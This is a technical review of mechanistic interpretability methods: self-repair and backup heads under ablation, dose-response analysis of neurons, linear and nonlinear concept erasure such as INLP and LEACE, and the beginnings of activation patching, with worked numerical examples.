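When researchers ablate a component, later components often change what they do, and part of the lost effect comes back. Measuring this requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. If one holds the final normalization step fixed, the logit of a token is a sum of contributions, one from each component that writes to the residual stream. A component's contribution, called its direct effect (DE), is the dot product of its output with the vector the model uses to score that token. If nothing downstream responded to an ablation, the logit would change by exactly the change in direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore define

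self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE.

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. Ablating the head reduces this to about zero, so the change in direct effect (ΔDE) is −0.5. If the token's logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated single heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models on ordinary text, focusing on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that the model sometimes performed better without the head. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clean explanation.

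*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) had already reported the same backup behavior in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completing factual statements. In the paper's examples, when a whole attention layer was ablated, one later attention layer contributed more to the answer and the other attention layers hardly changed. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup behavior comes from dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so backup behavior doesn't require it.

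Part of the repair is arithmetic. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the stream, so the new scale S′ is smaller and the division amplifies everything that remains. For a head with nothing after it except this normalization, Rushing and Nanda derive

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

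If a token has a logit of 10, a head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. This is a self-repair of 0.19, even though no other head or neuron has changed its output. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. The replacement value therefore affects self-repair as well as the initial damage.

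Erasure is another source of self-repair. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7x, so together they contribute 0.3x. If the head is ablated, the neuron also stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and traced much of it to a few neurons in the last MLP layer, though different neurons were responsible on different prompts. For one head in Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

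Neither rescaling nor anti-erasure involves a second copy of the information the head carried, so a behavior that survives an ablation because of them may still depend on information that the network encodes only once.

### The circuit with backup heads

IOI is the best-studied case in which other heads do take over. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads. Some of them detect that "John" has occurred twice. Four S-inhibition heads move this information to the last position, where it steers the attention of later heads away from "John". Three name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, which perhaps keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

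When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the margin fell by only 5% because other heads had started writing the name directly. Wang and colleagues called the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers. Four of them behave much like name movers in the intact model, two copy both names equally, and two lean toward the wrong name.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with their own prompts. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the eight backups along with them did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. If the heads' contributions were additive, that ratio would be 1. The backups' total direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 in the intact model to 1.68 after the name movers were removed. To check that this increase mattered, Gong and colleagues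 removed the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs, and the margin dropped by a further 0.57. This further drop is only about half of the 1.11 increase in the backups' direct contribution, perhaps because other components adjust when the backups can't.

Ablating three heads is not enough to remove the behavior, even though those heads do most of the copying in the intact model. The exact minimum is unknown. Wang and colleagues also tested whether their 26-head circuit was complete by ablating the same heads from the circuit alone and from the full model, then comparing the two margins. The margins were close for random sets and for whole classes of heads, such as the name movers. But a greedy search found sets for which they differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin, which shows that the circuit omits components that become important when certain heads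 are missing.

### Finding a backup by removing what it backs up

Gong and colleagues turned the difficulty into a method. One supplies a set S of main components, and the method asks of every other component u whether ablating it does more damage once S is gone. Let z₀ be the intact model's logits, z_u the logits after ablating u, z_S the logits after ablating S, and z_{S∪u} the logits after ablating both. The score is

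comp_u(S) = ℰ(z_S − z_{S∪u}) − ℰ(z₀ − z_u).

ℰ measures the size of a change in logits as the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over inputs. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no change. An irrelevant component scores about zero, as does one that is equally important with and without S, while a backup scores above zero.

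They prove that no measurement of single components in the intact model can identify backup components in general. For example, suppose the output is the larger of two signals, 2 from a main component and 1 from a backup, and a third component also has the value 1 but no connection to the output. The backup and the unconnected component have the same activation, and ablating either one or changing its value slightly leaves the output unchanged. Any score computed from these measurements must therefore be the same for both. But if the main component is removed, the output becomes 1 and comes entirely from the backup.

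The comparison measures interactions between u and the main components. With one main component, the growth in u's effect equals a single interaction term, the damage from ablating both components minus the summed damage from ablating each alone. With three main components, the growth is exactly the sum of seven interaction terms, one for each way of combining u with one or more of the three. A researcher can get this sum without measuring each term separately, and the number of measurements grows only in proportion to the number of candidates.

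On IOI, S was the three name movers and the candidates were the other 141 heads. Gong and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Their score reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model and 0.758 for the size of each head's effect after the removal, without subtracting its earlier effect. They also removed other sets of three heads, chosen from similar layers to do similar damage and change the output by a similar amount. Removing these sets gave an area of 0.40 ± 0.13, no better than chance. The backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to a general disturbance of the network.

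The comparison with 0.665 somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because Wang and colleagues picked the eight backups by their influence after the name movers were removed, which favors any score computed under the same condition. A score close to their original criterion reached 0.971. Holding heads at their outputs from the intact model tests the method without relying on those labels. After the name movers were removed, doing this to the eight highest-scoring heads eliminated 0.90 of the margin, compared with 0.27 ± 0.37 for eight random heads. Across a wider set of twelve tests covering four kinds of heads, the score agreed in direction with measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123.

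When an ablation fails to remove a behavior, the method can suggest which attention heads to add to the ablated set. This helps measure how hard the behavior is to remove, but the method can't guarantee that the resulting set is minimal, and it requires someone to have already found the main components.

### Ablation as a dose

A backup in this account is a component that does little until another one fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, that components that appear to compensate were already counteracting the main component, and that ablation only releases that opposition. A single deletion can't distinguish these explanations, since both predict that the later component's contribution rises, so one has to weaken the main component by degrees.

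They asked four language models whether short factual statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted attribute. Suppose a neuron takes the value a(x) on a statement and a(x′) on its partner, with midpoint m and difference Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Setting the neuron to a value v then gives it the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

At λ = +1 the neuron keeps its own value, at λ = −1 it takes its partner's, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two, so it no longer distinguishes the statements. Doses beyond −1 push it past its partner's value.

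The scale shows that zero ablation can reverse or strengthen a neuron's signal instead of removing it. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. On the true statement, Δ is −2 and zero ablation gives a dose of −2, so the neuron signals falsehood more strongly than it would on the false statement. On the false statement, Δ is +2 and the dose is +2, so ablation strengthens the original signal. Both are spoofing, and the dose measures its size. Mean ablation is neutral on average when the reference inputs are balanced, but not on each prompt. For two of the IOI name mover heads, the median dose was close to zero, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 8% of prompts for one head and 40% for the other.

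Ahmad and colleagues then looked for the neurons that carry the verdict. They found one in Llama-3-8B and two in each of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Setting these core neurons to their values from the other statement in the pair lowered the true-false margin, summed over both statements, by 52.7% to 56.6%. In Llama it fell from 7.78 to 3.67.

That is a large effect for one neuron, but the percentage is relative to the original margin. Replacing every activation with its value on the partner statement would move the margin to −7.78, so the neuron accounts for about a quarter of a full reversal. In the three models checked, the average verdict was still correct on both kinds of statement at λ = −1 and flipped somewhere between −1 and −3. Flipping the verdict therefore takes one or two neurons if a researcher may push them past any value the partner statement gives them, and more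 if not.

Next they measured how components further along respond. For each downstream direction r, usually a single neuron, the contribution E is the amount of margin lost when r takes the value it has on the partner statement, with the core at dose λ when the model reads the statement and at the mirror-image dose when it reads the partner. A positive E means that r supports the verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it. Between −1 and +1 they found that

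E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

Here own is r's contribution when the core is neutral, and the slope γ measures how r's contribution changes with the core. r is called a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if γ is positive. One neuron in Gemma had a contribution of −2.1 in the intact model and +1.1 when the core had its partner's value. A straight line through these two points gives a γ of about −1.6 and, at λ = 0, an own of about −0.5.

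Of the 81 downstream directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with R² from 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues selected the directions because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may be specific to that selection. Most slopes were also far smaller than the Gemma neuron's, with a median of about 0.03 for neurons.

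### Standing opposition or recruited backups

A straight line is evidence against a backup that stays off until the loss reaches some level and then switches on, because that backup's contribution would be flat at first and rise later. It doesn't quite rule out such a backup, because if the switching level differs from prompt to prompt, an average over many prompts can still rise smoothly. Ahmad and colleagues concede that their intermediate doses show that the response is smooth, but not that a line fits better than every other smooth curve.

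Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the IOI circuit, where other researchers had chosen the task and the heads. They varied two name movers, and seven of the ten later heads followed the law, all with negative slopes. A negative name mover had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886. The others, most of them backups, had slopes between −0.018 and −0.127. They conclude from this that the reported backup behavior is the release of a coupling already active in the intact model.

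"Opposition" is accurate for the negative name mover but too strong for the backups, since a head with a negative slope can still contribute positively at every dose. A head with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.1 contributes 0.4 in the intact model and 0.6 when the name movers signal the wrong name. Gong and colleagues' figures suggest something like this, because the backups as a group already contributed +0.57 before any ablation. They also found that the backups' response grows with the number of name movers removed, as a standing coupling would predict. The backups seem to support the correct answer in the intact model, but less than they do when the name movers are removed.

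The two sides also give different figures for the role of normalization, but the figures measure different things. Ahmad and colleagues say that normalization explains at most 4.5% of the response they examined. Rushing and Nanda sometimes credit it with perhaps 30% of self-repair, but their figure is relative to the direct effect of the ablated head. They divide the boost due to normalization by that direct effect, cap the result between 0 and 100% on each token, and average over the tokens where the head matters most. In their own example, the direct effect is 0.5 and self-repair is 0.3, so 30% of the direct effect would be 0.15, which is half of the self-repair.

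The 4.5% figure is the most that rescaling could explain of the change in any of three neurons' contributions when the core moves toward or past its partner's value. Such a swap puts a new signal into the residual stream and doesn't necessarily shorten it, whereas a deletion usually does. Ahmad and colleagues say their bound doesn't apply to deletion, so both figures can be correct. Gong and colleagues provide a third figure, for deletion on IOI. When they froze the normalization, the backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their effect, which leaves roughly a fifth for rescaling to explain. The growth in the other heads' effects shrank more, and the area under the curve for finding the backup heads rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

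### Several copies or several readers

A behavior can survive the loss of its main components because the network encodes the information more than once, or because several components can read a single encoding. The IOI experiments favor the second explanation for the name movers and their backups. When Rushing and Nanda fed the backups the residual stream that the name movers read, the backups began to move names as well, so both groups evidently respond to the same signal.

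Rushing and Nanda suggest a reason, the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a prediction of the next token and each layer reduces the remaining error, so a head does less when the name has already been written. The weights of GPT-2 small give this some support. Ahmad and colleagues found that later heads responded more strongly when their query weights, which help determine where a head attends, lined up with the name movers' output directions (a rank correlation of 0.82). They found no such relation for the weights that determine what a head copies. This is consistent with the name movers' output affecting where later heads attend.

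Whether the code is redundant then depends on the position. Several heads copy "Mary" to the last position, and each is a carrier there. At the position of "Mary" itself, the name movers and the backups all seem to read from one source. Ablating heads at the copying stage counts the heads that read from that source, so a high count is weak evidence that the network encodes the name many times. The count could also be lower one step earlier. The copying heads depend on the four S-inhibition heads to avoid "John", and Rushing and Nanda cite these as a kind of component that later layers can't easily duplicate. If ablating those four heads destroyed the behavior, the low count would reflect a bottleneck in the route to the output, and the encoding of the name would be unchanged.

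The dose law gives a test for a second carrier. At λ = 0 the core has the same value on both statements, so a downstream direction that still supports the verdict must get its information by another route. This contribution is called *own*, and it should be positive for a real second carrier. The Gemma neuron fails the test, with an *own* of about −0.5. At λ = −1 the core signals the wrong verdict, and the neuron supports the right one because it opposes the core. A deletion study could therefore easily list the neuron as a backup.

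However, when Ahmad and colleagues set the core neurons to their partner's values, the three models they checked still gave the right answer on average, even though the neurons that mattered most now favored the wrong one. Other components must therefore also carry information about whether the statement is true. The experiments don't show whether those components form a redundant code or a distributed one.

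## Linear erasure: how many directions must be removed

Counting ablated components is a poor way to measure information that lies along a direction spanning many of them. Linear erasure removes the direction itself, so difficulty is measured by the number of directions removed. Stopping the behavior of the four toy networks took 1, 4, 3 and 1 component ablations. But in each network the carriers all rise together when the information is present, so projecting out the one direction that weights them equally sets every carrier to zero, and the difficulty measured in directions is 1 for all four networks.

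Erasure studies also usually count an edit as successful when a newly trained linear classifier can no longer predict the label from the edited activations, rather than when the network's behavior disappears. For gender in BERT, estimates of how many directions must be removed range from one to about a hundred, and the difference is due entirely to the method.

### Two counts for the same label

The older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), comes from *Null It Out* (2020). It repeats the basic erasure step, each time deleting the direction of a linear classifier trained on what remains, until a new classifier fails to predict the label. According to *Null It Out*, the repetition is needed because several directions can each partly capture the label.

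Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, fix the number of directions in advance and search for the best ones to remove. They set up a game between a classifier with weights θ and an eraser that chooses the projection P:

min_θ max_P Σ_n ℓ(y_n, θᵀP x_n),

where x_n is an activation, y_n its label and ℓ the classification loss. Training alternates between a step on θ that lowers the loss and a step on P that raises it. The average of two projections is usually not a projection, which makes the set of projections awkward to search, so they search a larger set that includes such averages and bring P back into it after every step. They call this method R-LACE.

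They compared the two methods on short biographies labeled with each person's gender and profession. They took activations from the last layer of a frozen BERT, which they did not train further, and compressed them to 300 dimensions before the comparison.

| Method | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
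| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

Removing one R-LACE direction brings the classifier down to chance, which is 53.5% (the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender), whereas INLP needs to remove about 100. Someone who had run only INLP might have concluded that BERT spreads gender over a hundred dimensions. The choice of directions also matters when the number is the same. Removing 100 directions lowers profession accuracy by 7.2 points with INLP and 1.9 points with R-LACE.

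A much simpler method gets a similar result. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) subtract one class's average activation from the other's and project out the difference. On the gender experiments from *Null It Out*, this single projection hid the gender label about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between unrelated words less. INLP scored better on one test of biased word associations, possibly because it removes subtler traces of gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues think this is unlikely, because most of INLP's effects appeared after linear classifiers could already no longer predict gender.

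### Why one direction is enough for two classes

The success of a single projection is not a fact about BERT, as Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved. Let X be the activation, a vector of d numbers, and let Z be the label, written as k zeros and ones with a single 1 marking the class. The cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ has d rows and k columns, and its entry (i, j) is the covariance between neuron i and membership in class j. Belrose and colleagues count a label as linearly erased if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss. They show that an affine edit r(x) = Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a fixed vector, erases the label if and only if

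PΣ_XZ = 0.

The proof starts from the class averages. Let p_j be the frequency of class j, μ_j the average activation in that class, and μ the overall average. Column j of Σ_XZ equals p_j(μ_j − μ), so Σ_XZ is zero exactly when every class has the same average activation.

If every class mean μ_j equals the overall mean μ, a linear predictor does no better than a constant guess under any convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss within class j is at least the loss at the average prediction, which for a linear predictor is its prediction at μ_j. Since every μ_j equals μ, this prediction is the same for all classes, and guessing it for every input does at least as well.

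Now suppose that some class average differs from μ, so that column j is a nonzero vector c. Predict membership in class j by p_j + ε c·(x − μ), and measure the squared error, which is a convex loss. Its expected value is

p_j(1 − p_j) − 2ε‖c‖² + ε² Var(c·X).

The first term is the error of the best constant guess. For a small enough positive ε, the second term outweighs the third, so the linear predictor has lower error than the constant guess. Linear erasure therefore requires zero cross-covariance. After the edit, the cross-covariance is Cov(PX + b, Z) = PΣ_XZ, which gives the theorem.

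The minimum number of directions to remove is the rank of Σ_XZ, because an erasing edit must remove the whole space that the columns span, and removing that space is sufficient. Every input belongs to exactly one class, so the k entries of Z always add up to 1. A constant has zero covariance with everything, so the k columns add up to zero and the rank is at most k − 1. For a binary label, the rank is therefore at most one.

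A linear eraser only has to make the class averages coincide. Two averages always lie on a line, and three always lie in a plane. Removing one direction is therefore enough for a binary label, whether the network encodes it in one neuron, in fifty copies or along a curved surface. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) also note in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* that the number of classes alone determines how many dimensions linear erasure methods remove. So the minimum rank depends on how many classes the label has, not on how many dimensions the encoding uses.

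The one exception is that the rank falls below k − 1 when the class averages lie in a space of fewer dimensions, as when three averages fall on one line. A low count for a label with many classes would then be evidence of how the network arranges the averages. But averages estimated from a finite sample almost never line up exactly, so a researcher would have to decide how much deviation to allow.

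### Why INLP removes so many

INLP removes the direction that best predicts the label, which is generally not the direction in which the class averages differ. For example, take two classes of equal size in two dimensions, with averages (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where both coordinates have variance 1 and covariance 0.5 within each class.

The label affects only the first coordinate, but the second also helps predict the label because the two coordinates share noise. Subtracting half of the second coordinate from the first cancels some of this noise, so the best linear classifier points along (2, −1). If the classes are Gaussian, this classifier is right about 88% of the time.

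Deleting the direction (2, −1) leaves the perpendicular direction, (1, 2)/√5. The class averages still differ along it, at ±1/√5, or about ±0.45, and a new classifier is right about 65% of the time. INLP then deletes this direction too, which removes the whole space. Deleting (1, 0) instead leaves only the second coordinate, which has the same distribution in both classes, so the minimum number of directions to remove is 1, although INLP removes 2.

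Noise can also change the count when the network stores several copies of the label. Suppose two neurons each carry the label plus independent noise. If the noise is equally strong in both, the best classifier weights them equally, its direction matches the difference between the class averages, and INLP stops after one round. If one neuron is noisier, the classifier gives it less weight and INLP needs two rounds, even though the number of copies is still two.

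Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about this problem in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. They draw two independent Gaussian numbers S and N, let the label be the sign of S, and let the activation be (S + aN, N). Changing a only rewrites the same information in other coordinates, since subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first always recovers S. Removing one direction is enough to erase the label for every a, but an idealized version of INLP with unlimited data stops after one round if a = 0 and after two rounds otherwise. In a related test with eight dimensions and a target made of two numbers, the count was 2 in the original coordinates and 8 in every remixed version, with 50 versions tried at each of four mixing strengths.

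Jin and colleagues found the same sensitivity in V-JEPA2, a video model, when predicting from its activations whether a hand was touching an object. Before erasure, the label was equally readable in the original and remixed coordinates. After ten rounds, a newly trained classifier's area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance) averaged 0.665 in the original coordinates and 0.776 in the remixed ones. They object in particular to work on video models by Joseph and colleagues, who counted how many orthogonal probes they could train before accuracy fell to chance and interpreted the resulting tens of directions as a distributed code.

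The objection that a trained network comes with its own coordinates, and that remixing them arbitrarily is unfair, has some merit. The normalization step in a transformer depends on the length of the residual stream, which a rotation preserves but a general remixing does not. Jin and colleagues accept that researchers may study the geometry of the original coordinates if they declare it as part of what they measure. The INLP count then describes how widely a label's correlations spread through the activations under a particular classifier and stopping rule. That may matter to someone building a probe, but the two-dimensional example shows that the count can exceed the number of directions in which the label has any effect.

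### The smallest edit that erases

Many edits satisfy PΣ_XZ = 0, including the one that sets every activation to zero. Belrose and colleagues derive the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance, and call it least-squares concept erasure (LEACE):

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

Here W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. So LEACE centers and whitens the activation, finds the part in the subspace responsible for the correlation with the label, converts that part back to the original coordinates, and subtracts it from the original activation.

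For a binary label this simplifies to

r(x) = x − c · (cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ))/(cᵀΣ⁻¹c),

where c is the difference between the class averages and Σ is the covariance of all the activations, assumed invertible. The vector Σ⁻¹c is the direction of the best least-squares classifier, the one that INLP would delete. LEACE uses it to measure how much to subtract but subtracts along c. In the two-dimensional example, the result is

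(x₁, x₂) → (0.5x₂, x₂).

LEACE replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second. Projecting out (1, 0) would give (0, x₂). Both edits erase the label and remove one direction, but the mean squared change is 1.75 for LEACE and 2 for the projection. LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that is predictable from the second, because that part doesn't depend on the label.

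### Errors from finite samples

The theorem concerns exact averages, but researchers have to estimate them. Jin and colleagues generated activations with 1,024 dimensions in which the label was the sign of the first coordinate, so removing that coordinate erases the label completely. When they estimated the direction from 100 examples and removed it, a fresh classifier still reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.881. With 8,000 examples, it reached 0.572. The classifier did well in the 100-example case only because the direction was poorly estimated, but a researcher who saw that result might conclude that the label has a second direction.

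Testing the eraser on the data used to fit it causes the opposite error. Suppose a projection makes the two class averages coincide exactly on a dataset, and we classify each example by the nearer of the two averages computed from the other examples. Leaving an example out moves its own class's average away from it, so the other class's average is closer and the classifier gets it wrong. Johansson (2024) proved in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* that this happens to every example that isn't exactly at its class average.

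Accuracy therefore falls to zero rather than to chance, so the projection has made the arrangement of the data depend on the labels. Johansson also ran INLP on BERT encodings of movie- and product-style reviews, and accuracy at predicting the erased sentiment fell far below chance. An algorithm that groups each example with those least like it could often recover the original classes perfectly. Fitting the eraser on separate data avoids this problem.

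### What a cost of zero or one can hide

An activation can determine a label exactly even when linear erasure requires removing no directions. For example, let a and b be independent random signs, each +1 or −1, let the activation be (a, b), and let the label be their product. The positive class contains (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the negative class contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the cross-covariance between activation and label is already zero and no directions need to be removed. A small MLP can still recover the label by computing |a + b| − 1.

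Removing one direction can also be enough for linear erasure when the encoding has two dimensions. Suppose a network marks gender along the first axis for names and along the second for pronouns. Feminine names lie at (1, 0) and masculine names at (−1, 0), while feminine pronouns lie at (0, 1) and masculine pronouns at (0, −1). If names and pronouns are equally common in both classes, the class averages are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and projecting out (1, 1) makes them coincide. This moves feminine names to (0.5, −0.5) and masculine names to (−0.5, 0.5), so a linear classifier can still separate the names by gender. It fails on names and pronouns together only because the pronouns have the opposite arrangement.

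In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found this kind of leakage in image models. After LEACE had erased a facial attribute, classifiers could still recover it in all four models tested when the images shared a second attribute. For chest X-rays, the researchers erased information about whether the patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. A classifier given the erased activations of all patients together was worse at detecting the tube than a guess from the diagnosis alone, but the tube was still detectable within each diagnosis.

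One might try to erase the label both overall and within each diagnosis. He and colleagues prove that this is impossible without destroying the linear signal for the diagnosis, if the diagnosis and the label are associated. Suppose the activations average m₁ for patients with the diagnosis and m₀ for those without it, regardless of the tube. Let π₁ be the share of patients with a tube who have the diagnosis, and π₀ the share among those without a tube. The averages of the two tube groups then differ by

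(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀).

This is zero only if the two shares are equal or the diagnosis no longer affects the average.

He and colleagues therefore built a version of LEACE that instead erases a label within each class of the task. For a binary task, this can require removing two directions, one for each class. In the gender example, erasing the label separately for names and pronouns also removes two directions, which matches the encoding. Researchers can thus learn more about an encoding from the count if they know which contexts to separate, but the count then also depends on that choice.

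Linear erasure does not always stop a linear classifier from predicting the label. Suppose the activation is a single number, equally likely to be −1, −1 or 2 in one class and 1, 1 or −2 in the other. Both classes average zero, but guessing the class from the sign is right two-thirds of the time. The theorem does not rule this out because it covers only convex losses, and classification error is not convex. A classifier trained in the usual way, by minimizing a convex loss, would not find this rule.

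### Part of speech and the choice of eraser

Erasure can also test whether a network uses a label. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, a researcher erases a label from one layer, runs the rest of the network and measures how much its predictions worsen. Elazar and colleagues erased the label with INLP. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on BERT, using 18 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, as the label.

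Each round of INLP removed up to 18 directions, one for each tag. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 directions, the number the theorem gives for 18 classes. It would remove 17 from any network whose class averages had no special arrangement, so this number is almost no evidence about how BERT encodes grammar.

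The two methods also had their largest effects at different layers. INLP hurt BERT's word predictions most at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues conclude that BERT's reliance on part of speech is concentrated in layer 11, and they consider the INLP result hard to attribute to part of speech because INLP removed hundreds of dimensions. But linear erasure leaves nonlinear traces of the label, and later layers may use these to make the label linearly readable again, which could also explain LEACE's weak effect in early layers.

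Concept scrubbing addresses this by applying an eraser at every layer. The researcher fits the first layer's eraser, runs the edited activations through to the second layer, fits the next eraser there, and repeats this through the last layer, because each edit changes what later layers receive. Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from several language models with LEACE and with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which projects out the columns of Σ_XZ without adjusting for correlations between neurons. In the two-dimensional example, SAL is the edit that gives (0, x₂).

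| Loss, in bits per byte of text | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Random directions erased | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Part of speech erased with LEACE | 1.73 | 3.57 |
| Part of speech erased with SAL | 3.24 | 4.17 |
| Guessing from word frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Erasing random directions, a common control, did almost no harm, so the label's directions matter to these models. The measured effect depends on the erasure method. LEACE and SAL remove the same number of directions and give the same guarantee against linear predictors, but in LLaMA the loss rises by 1.04 bits with LEACE and by 2.55 bits with SAL. Belrose and colleagues say that someone using only SAL would have overestimated the effect of part of speech.

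LEACE may overestimate it too. In Pythia 6.9B, the loss after scrubbing with LEACE is higher than the loss from predicting each word from word frequency alone. Losing part of speech can't explain this by itself, since the frequency prediction doesn't use earlier words' parts of speech either. The edited activations must be adding errors of their own, much as a badly chosen replacement value does in ablation. LEACE minimizes the change in the activations rather than the damage to the output, so another eraser that satisfies the same condition might do less damage.

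Finding one direction that controls a behavior does not rule out others. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports several independent directions that each influence whether a model refuses a request.

### The cost of nonlinear erasure

After Ravfogel and colleagues removed one direction from a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting whether a word was male- or female-biased fell from 100% to almost 50%. Two nonlinear classifiers, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, still scored above 90%. A transformer's MLPs are also nonlinear, so later layers may still be able to recover the label after linear erasure.

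Every classifier fails only if the edited activations have the same distribution in each class, not just the same average. Saillenfest and Lemberger choose how many dimensions to keep, then train a projection to reduce a distance between the class distributions that is zero only when the distributions are identical. The number of classes no longer determines how many dimensions must be removed. Removing more hides the label better but also destroys more of the other information, and they find no number that is best in general.

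Other methods don't use projections, so there are no removed directions to count. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train a series of small networks that gradually transform the activations until they are statistically independent of the label. They then measure how much accuracy is lost on another task. On the BERT biographies, the best earlier method left accuracy at predicting gender about 8 points above chance, while Obliviator brought it close to chance. Profession accuracy fell less with activations from Llama and DeepSeek models than with BERT's. Akbari and colleagues take this to mean that the loss reflects how a particular model entangles gender with profession, rather than an unavoidable link between the two.

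That may be partly right, but how much other information is lost again depends heavily on the eraser. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains one network to produce an erased vector and another to rebuild the original activation from that vector plus the label. If the rebuilding succeeds, the erased vector has kept everything except the label, while a separate penalty pushes it toward independence from the label. When gender accuracy on the BERT biographies was about 56%, close to chance, profession accuracy was about 74%. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy with Obliviator was about 56%, or 61% when its training used the profession labels. The activations came from the same model, so BERT's encoding can't explain the gap of 13 to 18 points.

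Simai and colleagues prove that perfect rebuilding and perfect independence together guarantee complete erasure with nothing else lost. The proof assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the label. This assumption doesn't strictly hold for the biographies, where gender and profession are correlated, but in simulations small violations did little damage.

Belrose and colleagues suspect that, for networks in general, no practical method can prevent every nonlinear classifier from predicting a label without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They point out that activations could in principle contain a label in encrypted form. Every classifier that anyone could feasibly train would then fail on the unedited activations, so the measured difficulty of erasure would be zero, as it is when the classifiers are linear and the label is the product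 of two signs.

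## Activation patching: how many places must be changed together

Unlike ablation and erasure, which remove information from a network, activation patching replaces it with values that the same network computed on a second input. The difficulty is measured by the number of places a researcher has to patch at the same time before the output changes. A place is usually one layer at one token position, or one attention head.

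### Restoring and corrupting

Activation patching copies activations between a clean run, in which the model shows the behavior, and a corrupted run on an altered input, in which it doesn't. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient for the behavior. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the clean activations they replace are necessary. The size of the smallest denoising patch that restores the behavior measures how hard the behavior is to produce, and the size of the smallest noising patch that eliminates it measures how hard it is to remove.

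Calling a patch "sufficient" means only that it is enough in combination with everything the two runs share. Suppose patching activations from "Jane walked because" into the run on "John walked because" makes the model continue with "she". The John run already supplies the grammar and every component that turns a gender into a pronoun, so the patch does not have to.

Noising and denoising are both needed, because noising one component at a time misses the inputs to an OR gate, and denoising one at a time misses the inputs to an AND gate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the component that combines the inputs appears in every test, because all the information passes through it. A researcher who ran only the test that misses the inputs would find only that component and might conclude that the code is in one place.

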